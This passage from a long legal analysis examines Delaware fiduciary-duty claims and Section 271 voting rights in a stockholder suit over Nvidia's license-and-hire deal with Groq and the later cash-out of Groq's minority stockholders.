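The plaintiffs would then have to show that Ross or Madra misled the board. The directors must have known that the two were leaving, because Groq announced it together with the license. They may not have known when the job talks began, how much stock Nvidia was offering, or whether Nvidia would have paid Groq more and its employees less. Concealing such facts could amount to disloyalty. If Ross and Madra told the board everything, this argument for entire fairness review would probably fail, as it did in the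 Paratek case.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025, nine months before the Groq deal, Delaware made it easier for conflicted directors and large stockholders to avoid liability. Senate Bill 21, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), rewrote Section 144 of the state's corporation statute.

The old version had a limited purpose. If informed directors or stockholders approved a deal in which a director had an interest, that interest alone did not make the deal void. A court could still examine whether the directors had breached their duties. Under the new version, proper approval can also protect directors and officers from damages and court orders over the conflict, as Open Casebook explains. For a deal without a controlling stockholder, any one of three things is enough:

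1. A majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts about the conflict.
2. A majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders approve or ratify the deal, and the vote is informed and free of coercion.
3. The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

For the first option, the current text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors to approve or recommend the deal if most of the board is conflicted. Groq allegedly had no such committee, so that option would be unavailable if most of its directors were conflicted. If most were disinterested, their ordinary vote could be enough, even without an auction or a fairness opinion. The plaintiffs would then have to argue that the vote was uninformed, in bad faith or grossly negligent.

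The statute counts a director as conflicted if a personal benefit or relationship would "reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". A director is not conflicted merely because an interested investor chose them for the board. This could help an outside expert nominated by one of the funds, but it would do little for a partner in the fund. Another provision creates a strong presumption that certain directors are disinterested, but Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) explains that it applies only to public companies, so Groq's directors can't use it.

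The second option could become important because the statute lets stockholders ratify a deal after the fact, and Globes reports an allegation that Groq's stockholders voted on the deal some months after the signing. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) says ratification can even protect deals made before the law changed.

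But Groq would have had to exclude the votes of people with a material interest in the deal, probably including Ross and Madra, many employees with large Nvidia awards, and any fund that received valuable special benefits. The remaining voters would also have needed to know about the executives' talks about jobs and the funds' benefits. If Groq had made payment of the license money conditional on a yes vote, the plaintiffs could have called the vote coerced. Still, ratification requires only a majority of the votes cast, so a small group of former employees and outside investors might have ratified the deal if most of the others had not voted.

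If the defendants can't use either form of approval, they can still win by proving that the deal was fair. They would have had to prove nearly the same thing under the entire fairness standard before 2025, so this third option gives them little new protection.

Senate Bill 21 also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. An investor without a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the board now needs at least a third of the voting power, and managerial authority that amounts to control, to qualify. Several investors can count as a control group only if they have an agreement or understanding to act together. Before the change, a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk, who held about 22% of Tesla's stock, controlled the company for the purpose of setting his own pay.

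Ross and Social Capital, with estimated stakes of about 9% each, would have needed other investors to reach a third. Serving on the same board would not prove an agreement. If the plaintiffs proved one, the defendants could no longer rely on approval by ordinary directors. They would need a special committee, a stockholder vote that the deal required from the start, or proof of fairness. The rules are stricter when controlling stockholders buy out everyone else, so the issue matters more for the cash-out than for the license.

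In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, a stockholder argued that the new law was unconstitutional because it took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies and cancelled claims over earlier deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026 (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures*, 2026), in a unanimous decision (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*). Serebrin and Rubin therefore have little chance of avoiding the new rules by challenging their constitutionality.

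The amendments probably help Groq's independent directors, if it had enough of them, much more than they help Ross. If Section 271 required a stockholder vote, the amendments do not excuse the lack of one, because a court can still issue orders when a company fails to follow the statute's procedures.

### Protection from damages for carelessness

Groq's charter may give its directors another defense. Delaware law allows a charter to protect directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, even if they were grossly negligent, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal benefits. Nearly all venture-backed companies include such a provision, so Groq probably had one.

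This makes the missing fairness opinion and market check less useful to the plaintiffs. Independent directors whose only fault was working too quickly would probably owe no damages. The plaintiff in *Rostov* had to allege facts suggesting bad faith by each director, and could not rely on complaints about the board as a whole. The Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs need such a claim against each protected director even when entire fairness applies.

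Officers do not automatically get the same protection. In a 2008 case, directors of the software company i2 Technologies had let a manager lead the sale of a subsidiary to a group that included the manager. The group paid $3 million and resold the business about two years later for $25 million. The complaint adequately alleged that the directors were grossly negligent, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against them because the company's charter protected them. The court let a claim against the manager continue.

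Since 2022, companies have been able to extend the protection to senior officers for stockholders' direct claims, including class claims, but not for derivative claims. If Groq did so, Madra might have a defense to a class claim that alleged only carelessness. Neither Madra nor Ross could use the protection against a proven claim that they accepted a lower license fee in exchange for better personal terms.

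### Trados and the defense of a fair price

A board can win in court even if its process was bad, as the directors of Trados, a translation software company, did in 2013. Trados had several venture capital investors, and its board sold it in 2005 for $60 million. The board had adopted a bonus plan to keep managers interested in completing a sale, and the plan paid them $7.8 million. Preferred stockholders, who ranked ahead of common stockholders, were owed $57.9 million.

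| Recipient | With the bonus plan | Without the bonus plan |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | $7.8 million | $0 |
| Preferred stockholders | $52.2 million | $57.9 million |
| Common stockholders | $0 | $2.1 million |

The plan took about 10% of what preferred stockholders would otherwise have received and everything common stockholders would have received. A common stockholder sued. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest, so the defendants had to prove entire fairness. The defendants had not formed an independent committee or given common stockholders a separate vote, and they had paid little attention to common stockholders' interests. Laster found the process unfair.

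The directors still won because the common stock had no economic value before the sale. The preferred stockholders' claim grew by 8% a year, and Trados had no realistic prospect of growing fast enough to leave anything for common stockholders. The price was therefore fair even though common stockholders received nothing.

Groq's directors can't use this argument in the same form, because the judge could not decide the case by finding the common stock worthless. On the simplest assumptions, the license left about $13.43 billion after federal tax, roughly four times what investors had put into the company. Even if preferred stockholders had taken their money back first, common stockholders would have had a claim to billions.

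The directors could still use the broader reasoning in *Trados* to compare what stockholders received with what their shares had been worth. The after-tax fee was almost twice Groq's September valuation, and stockholders kept an interest in the remaining business for a time. If a judge valued Groq on its own at $7 billion or even $10 billion, the defendants would have a strong argument that the price was fair despite the process.

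Even proving that the price was fair might not be enough for the defendants to win. In 2015 Laster ordered Dole Food's chief executive and another officer to pay about $148 million over a buyout because they had misled the committee negotiating for stockholders, who might otherwise have obtained more. He did so even though he accepted for the sake of argument that the price might have fallen within a fair range. If Ross or Madra kept Groq's board from learning that Nvidia would pay a higher fee, *Dole* would be a better comparison than *Trados*.

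### The board's best case

The directors' strongest argument is probably that Nvidia offered an exceptional price for a company that was struggling to meet its goals. Two sources told Liu that Groq's annual revenue was close to $100 million around the time of the deal, which would make the $17 billion fee about 170 times revenue. The full $20 billion was nearly three times Groq's last valuation. Groq had reportedly first projected $2 billion in revenue for 2025, then cut that to $500 million.

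Groq's technical position also gave the board a reason to accept. Ross told Liu that the company's second-generation chip was delayed and had not reached large-scale production. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal is really about blocking Google's TPU momentum*, Nvidia had about $60 billion in cash and similar assets. It could have backed a rival chip company or continued with its own design. If Groq had announced an auction, it might have lost Nvidia's offer and alarmed its customers and engineers.

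This argument would be much stronger with evidence that Nvidia set a deadline or threatened to leave. Huang's remark about moving quickly suggests that Nvidia was in a hurry, but a buyer in a hurry may be willing to pay more. Groq was not about to run out of money, by Ross's account, so the directors had some room to bargain. Their records should show whether they asked for a higher fee and how Nvidia answered.

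The funds' interests support the board on this point. Social Capital, which held an estimated 9% of Groq, would have gained about $71 million from every extra $1 billion in the license fee. It had no evident claim on the Nvidia stock pool, so it had good reason to object if Ross and Madra tried to move money from the fee to employees. The board is therefore less likely to have deliberately sacrificed the license fee, unless the funds expected to recover more through their special rights in the company Nvidia left behind.

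## Whether stockholders had a right to vote

Groq's stockholders had a statutory right to vote on the Nvidia deal only if Groq sold, leased or exchanged substantially all of its assets. Serebrin and Rubin have good evidence that the deal covered most of what made Groq valuable. They will find it harder to show that a non-exclusive license counts as a sale, even when most of the engineers move to the buyer with it. By their own account, no Delaware court has directly decided that question.

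### The rule in Section 271

Under the old common law, a single stockholder could veto the sale of a company's whole business outside the ordinary course, as Garmisa (2021) explains in a Chicago legal newspaper. Section 271 of the Delaware Code, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, replaced that veto with majority rule. It lets a board "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of a company's property and assets if holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve. The company must call a meeting with at least 20 days' notice that states what stockholders will vote on.

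A majority of the outstanding stock is harder to get than a majority of the votes cast, because an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. If a company has 100 million shares and 60 million are voted, just over 50 million must be in favor, or about five out of every six votes cast.

A startup rarely needs to hold a stockholder meeting to approve a deal. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware law lets the holders of enough shares approve the deal by signing a written consent, and the company informs the other stockholders afterward. A company with a few large investors can collect the signatures in a day or two, so Groq's three-week timetable doesn't explain why there was no vote.

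The board most likely didn't hold a stockholder vote because it thought it didn't need one. It may also have wanted to avoid a document asking stockholders to approve the disposal of substantially all of Groq's assets, which would have contradicted the position that Nvidia was only taking a license. That position was also the reason for not filing under the merger review rules.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini tells startups that the approval a company needs also depends on its own governing documents. Groq's charter may have given preferred stockholders a separate vote on some deals. But the standard venture capital charter covers exclusive licenses but not non-exclusive ones, so a claim based on Groq's charter would probably depend on unusual wording in it.

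### How courts read "substantially all"

Most lawsuits over Section 271 have been about the words "substantially all", according to *DGCL Section 271 Doesn't Apply to Insolvent Corp.'s Asset Transfer* (2020), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog. The test for that phrase comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (1974). Signal started as an oil company in 1922 and from 1952 bought into shipping, snack food, aerospace and trucks. In December 1973 its board agreed to sell the oil business for about $480 million. A stockholder from a group with 12% of the shares sued to stop the sale.

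Chancellor William Quillen looked at both the amount of property and its importance to the company. A board needs stockholders' approval to sell assets if they are "quantitatively vital" to the company's operations and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. The sale of Signal's oil business failed both parts of the test because the business made up about a quarter of the company's assets, and buying and selling whole businesses had become normal for Signal. Quillen contrasted this with a company that has only one business and sells "the entire means of operating" it in a single transaction.

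The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Katz v. Bregman* (1981) went furthest in requiring a vote. Plant Industries had sold several unprofitable American subsidiaries and then agreed to sell its Canadian one, a steel drum maker that had been its only profitable operation for four years. The company planned to use the money to start making plastic drums. The court called this a "radical departure" from its successful business and held that stockholders had to approve the sale.

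Vice Chancellor Leo Strine took a stricter view in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.* (2004). Hollinger International had agreed to sell Britain's Telegraph newspaper group for $1.2 billion after an auction. Strine refused to read "substantially all" as "approximately half", and wrote that the statute does not require a vote whenever a company sells "a major asset or trophy". The company still had a profitable group of Chicago newspapers, which its controlling stockholder had recently been told was worth more than the Telegraph.

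| Case | Business for sale | Its share of the company | What the company would keep | Vote required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel* | Oil and gas | 26% of assets, 41% of net worth, about 15% of revenue and earnings | Trucks, aerospace and other businesses | No |
| *Katz* | Steel drums in Canada | 51% of assets, 44.9% of sales, 52.4% of pretax operating income | Cash to start making plastic drums | Yes |
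| *Hollinger* | The Telegraph group | About half of revenue and probably somewhat more than half of value | Newspapers in Chicago, Canada and Jerusalem | No |

The figures for *Katz*, which come from a case summary by LSD.Law, are close to those for *Hollinger*, so the cases came out differently mainly because of what each company would do next. Plant was leaving its only successful business, while International would still publish newspapers. *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary*, a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker, points out that International had also sold most of its Canadian newspapers, about half of its assets, without a vote in 2000. Nobody challenged that sale, so it is not a precedent, but Strine took it as a sign that investors expected the company to buy and sell newspapers.

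### How much of Groq's value the deal covered

Groq looks more like Plant than like Signal or International. It built its business around one technology, had no history of buying and selling divisions, and stopped designing chips after the deal. The defendants can answer that Groq ran a cloud service before the deal and still does. But that service attracted customers with Groq's own fast chips, and Groq is now preparing to install Nvidia's chips.

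The numbers depend heavily on what the court measures. Investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in August 2026. That included the $1 billion they had put in since June, so the business Groq kept was worth perhaps $2.5 billion.

| Measure | Share that went to Nvidia |
|---|---|
| License fee of $17 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for the business Groq kept | 87% |
| September 2025 valuation of $6.9 billion, less $2.5 billion for the business Groq kept | 64% |
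| Existing revenue | Close to 0% |

The 87% figure is the most favorable to the plaintiffs, but it is based on what the technology was worth to Nvidia, which may be far more than Groq gave up. The 64% figure avoids that problem by starting from Groq's value as an independent company. It is still rough, because the two valuations are eleven months apart and the cloud business grew in between. If the cloud business was worth less in December 2025 than in August 2026, the share that went to Nvidia was higher than 64%.

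The defendants would prefer to judge the deal by its effect on revenue. Nvidia said it bought no customer contracts or existing products, so Groq kept nearly all of its sales. Courts have considered revenue in every leading case, but it is a poor measure of a startup whose investors were paying for future chips.

An older case discussed in *Gimbel* supports looking at actual value. The company B.S.F. had sold stock that made up only 47.4% of its assets by book value, but the Court of Chancery found that the stock was worth at least 75% of the total and treated the sale as one of substantially all the assets. That case was about a promise to lenders, not Section 271, and the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on other grounds. But Strine also focused on economic value in *Hollinger*, because he saw Section 271 as a protection for "rational owners of capital".

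In 1996 the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a subsidiary that made up 68% of CERBCO's assets and was its main source of income was substantially all of the company's assets. Even the lower estimate for Groq is not far below 68%. If Groq had sold its patents, designs and chip business outright, it would probably have needed a stockholder vote.

### Whether a non-exclusive license is a sale, lease or exchange

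None of these cases involved a license. Signal, Plant and International were each giving up ownership of a business, while Groq kept its patents and designs. Bloomberg Law reported on the day of the announcement that Nvidia had paid for "the right to use" the technology.

Stockholders may have a right to vote even when the company keeps ownership, because the statute also covers leases. A company that leases its only factory to a competitor for 50 years still owns the building, but its stockholders get a vote because it can no longer operate there. A license resembles a lease because in both, the owner is paid to let someone else use the property.

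A lease normally keeps the owner from using the property, whereas Groq could go on using its designs and license them to Nvidia's competitors. It would be absurd to require a stockholder vote on every large non-exclusive license at a company such as Arm, whose business is licensing chip designs. Groq's license was far less routine, but it had the same legal form.

The wording of other laws and contracts also helps the defendants. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many states follow, covers a "sale, lease, exchange, or other disposition" that leaves a company without a significant continuing business. Delaware's statute does not include the words "other disposition". Standard venture capital charters expressly mention exclusive licenses. Groq's directors can argue that drafters who want a license to trigger a vote say so explicitly.

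Under Section 272 of Delaware's corporation law, a company can mortgage all of its assets without a stockholder vote, even though it may lose them all if it fails to repay the loan. The directors can cite this as evidence that the legislature did not intend stockholders to vote on every transaction that puts the whole business at risk.

A recent dispute over the display technology company Stream TV suggests that the Delaware Supreme Court will follow the text of Section 271 closely. In 2020 Vice Chancellor Laster held that the section did not apply when an insolvent company transferred its assets to secured creditors. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2022. Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* describes the issue as whether the statute had an unwritten exception for insolvency. The legislature then amended Section 272 to add a limited exception for secured creditors.

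That history helps both sides. The plaintiffs can argue that the court protected stockholders' votes even when a practical argument favored the board. The defendants can argue that a court that would not add an exception to the statute should not add a new kind of transaction to it either.

The plaintiffs' best answer is that the license was non-exclusive in name only. The National Law Review summary of the complaint calls it "nominally nonexclusive". If Groq could not develop the chips without its engineers, and no competitor wanted the designs without them, the rights it kept may have had little practical use. The terms of the license could strengthen this argument. A permanent license that covered every use of the technology and left Groq no rights in Nvidia's improvements would look much more like a sale than a five-year license for one product would. A promise not to license certain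 competitors would be even stronger evidence. Groq has not published any of these terms.

### Whether employees count as corporate assets

Groq did not own its engineers, so it could not have sold them. Each was free to refuse Nvidia's offer and stay at Groq or join another company. If Nvidia had recruited all of them without a license or any other agreement with Groq, stockholders would have suffered a serious loss but had no vote. Giving stockholders a vote in that case would have let them decide where engineers could work.

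Under Section 271, a company's assets include its goodwill, so the plaintiffs can point to the $14.4 billion of goodwill that Nvidia recorded from the deal. But goodwill in Nvidia's accounts includes the value of the workforce. In a statute about selling a business, the word more naturally means the reputation and customer relationships that a seller passes on, and Groq kept its name and customers.

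Groq owned its confidential know-how and the legal claims it gave up when it let Nvidia recruit its staff, so the plaintiffs don't need to argue that employees are property. However, waiving a legal claim is not obviously a sale.

In their March 2026 letter, Warren and Blumenthal quoted a statement that the deal would give Nvidia "all of Groq's assets". The plaintiffs can use the phrase to show how people saw the deal, but it is too broad, because Groq kept its data centers and cloud service.

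### Whether a court can treat the license and the hiring as one deal

If neither the license nor the hiring needed a vote on its own, the plaintiffs have to persuade the court to consider them together. Two Delaware doctrines lead to different answers on whether it should.

Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, a company that follows one section of the corporation statute need not also meet the requirements of another section that would have produced the same result. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963).

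Arco wanted to combine with another electronics company, Loral. In a merger, Arco's stockholders could have sought appraisal. Arco instead sold all its assets to Loral for 283,000 Loral shares, dissolved and distributed those shares to its stockholders, who had no appraisal right under that procedure. A stockholder called the plan a merger in disguise. The court agreed that the plan had the same result as a merger but held it legal because the two procedures were independent and a company could choose either.

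The doctrine is still in use. In 2018 stockholders of Dr Pepper Snapple gave up control of the company for cash and a minority interest in a larger one. A court ruled that they had no appraisal rights because a subsidiary, not Dr Pepper itself, was the party to the merger. JD Supra's *Structuring Around Stockholders* describes the ruling without naming the companies.

Groq's directors can rely on *Hariton* to defeat any claim that the deal was really a merger. The case helps them less with Section 271, because Arco had followed that section by holding a stockholder vote, in which about 80% of the stock approved the plan. The *Hariton* court distinguished two earlier cases because the companies in them had disregarded the rules on asset sales. Serebrin and Rubin accuse Groq of the same thing, rather than asking the court to apply the merger rules to a valid asset sale.

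The step-transaction doctrine, which Delaware courts borrowed from tax law, lets a judge treat several formally separate steps as one transaction. Courts use three tests, and meeting any one of them can be enough:

- Under the end-result test, the steps were parts of a single plan to reach a particular outcome.
- Under the interdependence test, one step would have made little sense without the others.
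- Under the binding-commitment test, the parties were already committed to the later steps when they took the first.

The plaintiffs have strong evidence for the first two tests. Groq itself announced the hiring as part of the license agreement, and Nvidia would have had much less use for a nearly finished chip without the people who could complete it. The third is harder to meet because the engineers were free to refuse.

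In a 2011 case about the media company Liberty Media, a trustee for bondholders argued that several spin-offs over about seven years had together disposed of substantially all of Liberty's assets. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to combine the transactions because Liberty had made each decision separately and for its own business reasons. The case concerned a bond contract governed by New York law, but it offers a useful contrast with Groq's deal, in which the license and the executives' departure were announced together on one day.

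A judge who considers the license and the job offers together may give less weight to the word "non-exclusive", although combining them does not by itself make them a sale. On paper, Groq could continue to develop and license its technology. If the same agreement took away the people it needed to do so, a judge could decide that Groq had in substance transferred the chip business.

Strine showed some willingness to think this way in *Hollinger*. International had argued that it was not selling any of its own assets, because a subsidiary at the end of a chain of companies owned the Telegraph. Strine warned that accepting this argument would make Section 271 "an illusory check" on boards of most public companies. He left the point undecided, as a memo by International's law firm Paul, Weiss notes, because the Telegraph was not substantially all of the assets anyway. The legislature addressed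 the problem in 2005 by amending the statute to cover the assets of wholly owned subsidiaries. The defendants can argue that license-and-hire deals should be left to the legislature too.

The defendants seem to have the better argument on the statute's wording. But the claim has a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, because whether the license was non-exclusive in practice is partly a question of fact. Vice Chancellor Will may prefer to decide that question after seeing the agreement and hearing what Groq's board expected to do with the technology.

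If the Section 271 claim fails, the plaintiffs could still argue that the directors acted unfairly by structuring the deal to avoid a vote. Delaware courts have held since *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971) that directors can breach their duties even when the statute permits their actions. In that case, directors had moved up a stockholder meeting to hinder their opponents. Will overturned a board's rejection of an activist investor's nomination notice in August 2026, according to A&O Shearman.

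In both of those cases, stockholders already had a right to elect directors, and the board interfered with it. Groq's stockholders would be asking a court for a vote that the statute did not give them. Strine rejected a similar request in *Hollinger*, although the stockholder who made it had been involved in misconduct, and Serebrin and Rubin had not.

### What stockholders voted on later

Globes reports that the plaintiffs allege stockholders voted on the Nvidia deal only several months after the signing. Groq may have combined that vote with one on its conversion into a limited liability company, which took place before August 2026. Delaware law requires holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve such a conversion.

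Other accounts describe the allegation a little differently. Rutz writes that there was no stockholder vote, while Tom's Hardware and Antena 3 report that the board denied "some" stockholders a vote. Under the second version, large investors could have signed a written consent before closing, and everyone else could have heard about it later. If those investors held a majority of the voting stock and approved the license itself, Groq would have satisfied Section 271 even though Serebrin and Rubin had no say. The plaintiffs' claim that the deal lacked advance approval suggests that there was no such consent or that the plaintiffs do not know of one.

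A vote held months after the deal could not easily replace one held before it. The statute allows a sale "when and as authorized" by stockholders, which implies that they must approve it first. By the time they voted, Nvidia had the technology and most of the engineers, and Groq had received most of the money, so a no vote could hardly have restored the chip business.

Delaware law allows companies to repair corporate acts that lacked proper approval. Under Section 204, the board identifies the defective act and the missing approval, and stockholders then give whatever approval the law originally required. The ratification takes effect as of the original date, but stockholders normally have 120 days to challenge it. Under Section 205, the Court of Chancery can instead validate the act after considering whether the company believed it had complied with the law and whether validation would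 harm anyone.

Will has used this power generously. In February 2023 she granted petitions from Lordstown Motors and more than a dozen other public companies whose stockholder votes had come into doubt, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Delaware Ruling Retroactively Validates De-SPAC Stockholder Votes Approving Share Increase Charter Amendments* (2023). Those companies had held votes they believed were valid, whereas Groq would be asking her to excuse not holding a vote at all.

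Using the procedure would also be awkward for Groq, because the company would have to treat the license as a transaction that had needed a vote. It could ask for validation only as a fallback, in case the court rejected its main argument. Validation would fix the missing approval but would not clear the directors of disloyalty.

Late approval can be enough in other situations. A&O Shearman reports that in September 2026, when Chancellor McCormick decided whether a majority had removed a director, she counted stockholder consents that had arrived after a lawsuit began. But stockholders can usually remove a director whenever they choose, while a vote on an asset sale is meant to let them decide before the company gives up the business.

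A later vote might still help the directors defend against the fiduciary claims. Except in deals with a conflicted controlling stockholder, an informed and uncoerced vote by disinterested stockholders is a full defense, according to Kahan and Rock's *Explicit and Implicit Bundling in Shareholder Voting on Cleansing Acts* (2025). But the same vote then decides both whether the deal goes ahead and whether claims against the directors survive. A Groq stockholder who wanted the license money and the right to sue would have had no way to vote for both.

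Many of these stockholders were current or former employees, who often know little about their company's finances. Anat Alon-Beck, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, has written about startups that make employees give up the right to inspect corporate records in return for stock. If Groq did this, employees would have depended almost entirely on what the board told them about the executives' pay and the funds' special benefits. Scholarship on license-and-hire deals has mostly covered antitrust and payments to investors, so the court will find little direct help on voting there.

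### Whether a vote would have changed the result

Under Section 271, every voting share counts equally, even if its holder has a conflict of interest. If the affiliated funds held a majority, they could have approved the deal by themselves. Their combined stake is not public, but they may not have needed a majority. Liu estimates that Ross and Social Capital held about 9% each. If the other three funds together held 20%, the group would have had 38% and needed just over 12 percentage points more, or about one in five of the remaining shares.

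A court would not refuse to enforce the statute just because the outcome of a vote was predictable. In *Hollinger*, one stockholder owned 18% of the company's equity but controlled 68% of the votes, so it could decide the outcome alone. Strine still considered whether the law required a vote before he ruled that it did not.

Other Groq stockholders would probably have approved too. Even after corporate tax, the license fee was nearly twice the company's last valuation. A stockholder who thought Groq should have received $25 billion would still have had reason to vote yes if the alternative was keeping shares worth much less.

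Scattered stockholders can vote to accept or reject an offer but can't make a counteroffer, which leaves them exposed to low bids, as *Shareholder Rights and the Bargaining Structure in Control Transactions* (Bubb 2024) explains. A vote protects them from a deal that is worse than keeping the company as it is, but it does much less to get them a larger share of what the buyer is willing to pay. For that they depend on the directors who negotiate for them, so the plaintiffs' claims about conflicts of interest may be worth more money than the claim about the vote.

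A vote could still have helped stockholders by giving them information and time. Directors who ask stockholders to approve a deal must disclose the important facts, which here would probably have included the $3 billion stock pool, the executives' job talks and the tax bill. Large investors might have objected to one of these and asked the board to negotiate further. A written consent signed by a few insiders would have given the other stockholders much less protection than a meeting with 20 days' notice.

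The investor in *Gimbel* used that time to get a court ruling. He learned of Signal's oil sale from the press on December 22, 1973, and sued two days later. The court held a hearing on January 4 and ruled on January 10, five days before the sale could close. Groq announced its deal on December 24, 2025, and, according to the complaint, closed it the same day.

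## How the remaining stockholders were bought out

After the license closed, Groq's stockholders still owned a company with patents, a cloud service and $4 billion due from Nvidia. Within eight months, Groq had bought out the minority stockholders. Serebrin and Rubin say that Groq paid too little for what remained of their investment, and that the funds represented on its board profited by staying invested. This claim involves less money than the license claims, but the price is easier to test because investors valued the same business again about eight weeks later.

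### From the license to the August round

Groq searched for other buyers without success, contacting 36 parties according to the complaint. The search probably took place in the first five months of 2026, because by late May Groq was asking its own investors for money instead.

*Groq targets $650 million fundraise after Nvidia licensing deal, Axios reports* (Rooprai, 2026) said on May 28 that investors had already received payouts and would soon get a final one. They could then invest in a new company, "Groq 2.0", which was raising up to $650 million. Reuters later confirmed this with its own source, in a version of the story published by WDEZ. Disruptive and Infinitum promised to cover whatever the other existing investors turned down, as The Next Web's *Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion and took its top engineers* also reported.

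On June 22 Groq (2026) announced that it had raised the $650 million from those two funds and from "investors who elected to reinvest". On August 17 Groq (2026), by then calling itself Groq LLC, announced another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Nvidia still only planned to join that round, and SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) noted that Groq did not say how much Nvidia would invest.

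Groq has not published the dates of the conversion and the cash-out. The National Law Review places the August valuation eight weeks after the cash-out in one passage and eight weeks after the June financing in another. The financing and the valuation were announced exactly 56 days apart, so the second count is right. The first is also right if Groq bought out the minority stockholders around the time of the June financing, which would fit the plan Reuters described in May.

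If Groq gave departing stockholders neither their share of the last $1 billion from Nvidia nor a right to collect it later, a former holder of 0.01% of the company lost about $79,000 after corporate tax, whatever the rest of the business was worth.

### How a conversion can end a stockholder's investment

Section 266 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a corporation become a limited liability company. The company keeps its contracts and debts, but its shares disappear. The plan of conversion can replace each share with an interest in the new company, with cash, or with nothing. Investors who intend to stay can first exchange their shares for interests in the new company, leaving only the others to be paid off.

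The board proposes the conversion, and the majority's approval binds stockholders who vote no. Before August 2022, the statute required every stockholder to agree. Under that rule, either Serebrin or Rubin could have stopped the conversion. The legislature then lowered the requirement to a majority and gave dissenting stockholders appraisal rights under Section 262.

The court values the shares as of the day the conversion takes effect and normally adds interest, and the stockholder doesn't have to prove that anyone did anything wrong. But the procedure is easy to miss:

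1. The company notifies stockholders that appraisal is available. If large investors approve the conversion by written consent, the notice can come up to ten days after it takes effect.
2. A stockholder who did not consent has 20 days from that notice to demand appraisal in writing. If the company holds a meeting instead, the demand must arrive before the vote.
3. Someone entitled to appraisal must file a petition within 120 days of the conversion.

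If the conversion took effect on June 22, the last day for a petition was October 20, more than two weeks after Serebrin and Rubin sued. No outlet has reported a petition. The two may have missed the 20-day deadline or signed away their right to appraisal. Startups often ask stockholders to waive appraisal of deals that the board and most investors support, and the Delaware Supreme Court enforced such a waiver against sophisticated investors in *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021). It is less clear whether that ruling covers an engineer who signed a standard form to get stock.

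The order of the two steps matters too, because members of an LLC have no appraisal right unless a contract gives them one. Casebriefsco's *Cygnus Opportunity Fund, LLC v. Washington Prime Group, LLC* describes the buyout of minority investors in Washington Prime, a shopping mall owner organized as an LLC. By the time they learned of the buyout, they were entitled only to $27.25 a unit, with no appraisal. In 2023, the Court of Chancery allowed fiduciary claims over the buyout to proceed.

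If Groq first converted everyone's shares into LLC interests and bought out the minority afterward, stockholders could have demanded appraisal only at the first step. Many would have seen no reason to do so unless Groq had told them about the planned buyout. If they received cash in the conversion itself, the choice between accepting it and demanding appraisal was much clearer.

A third route, a short-form merger, seems unlikely because the funds probably owned far less than 90% of Groq. Vivona's *Chancery Court Addresses Appraisal Rights in Delaware Short-Form Mergers* explains that a parent that owns at least 90% of a subsidiary's shares can merge with it without asking the subsidiary's board or stockholders. Minority stockholders in such a merger can normally sue only for appraisal, unless there was fraud or illegality. That limit would rule out most of this part of the lawsuit.

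### Fiduciary claims alongside appraisal

Appraisal pays only the stockholders who demanded it on time, which is probably one reason Serebrin and Rubin chose a class action for breach of fiduciary duty. Unlike in an appraisal, they have to show disloyalty, or conflicts of interest serious enough that the defendants must prove the buyout was fair.

The two kinds of case can also overlap. A stockholder in the MacArthur Group first sued for an appraisal of shares after the company became an LLC. The stockholder then learned from documents exchanged in the case that officers had used company money for personal purposes, and added fiduciary claims. In October 2025 the court refused to dismiss claims that the conversion had given insiders a special benefit by shielding them from future liability, according to the DealLawyers.com post *Entire Fairness* (2025). According to the opinion published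 by the Delaware Courts, the board had asked its lawyers within the same six months about protection from liability, the plaintiff's investment and restructuring the company.

An LLC agreement can reduce or remove the duties that managers owe investors. In *Palkon v. Maffei* (Counsel Stack), a decision about a corporation's move to Nevada, the Court of Chancery said its reasoning would also apply to a conversion into a Delaware LLC with similar effects. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2025 because protection against purely hypothetical future lawsuits was not a large enough benefit. A lawsuit was easier to foresee at Groq, whose directors converted the company a few months after a disputed $17 billion deal. Still, arguing that the conversion weakened the directors' duties would do little for Serebrin and Rubin if they stopped being owners at that point. The conversion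 doesn't remove any liability directors have for earlier conduct, and weaker duties afterward don't affect former stockholders.

Disruptive and Infinitum's joint financing promise may help the former engineers show the agreement that Delaware now requires for a control group. If a control group buys out everyone else, it needs approval from both an independent committee and the disinterested stockholders, or else proof that the deal was fair. The promise shows that two of the funds had agreed on something important, but not that they had agreed how to vote or run the company, or that they held enough votes to qualify as a control group. There is no similar public evidence of an agreement about the license.

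### The valuation method

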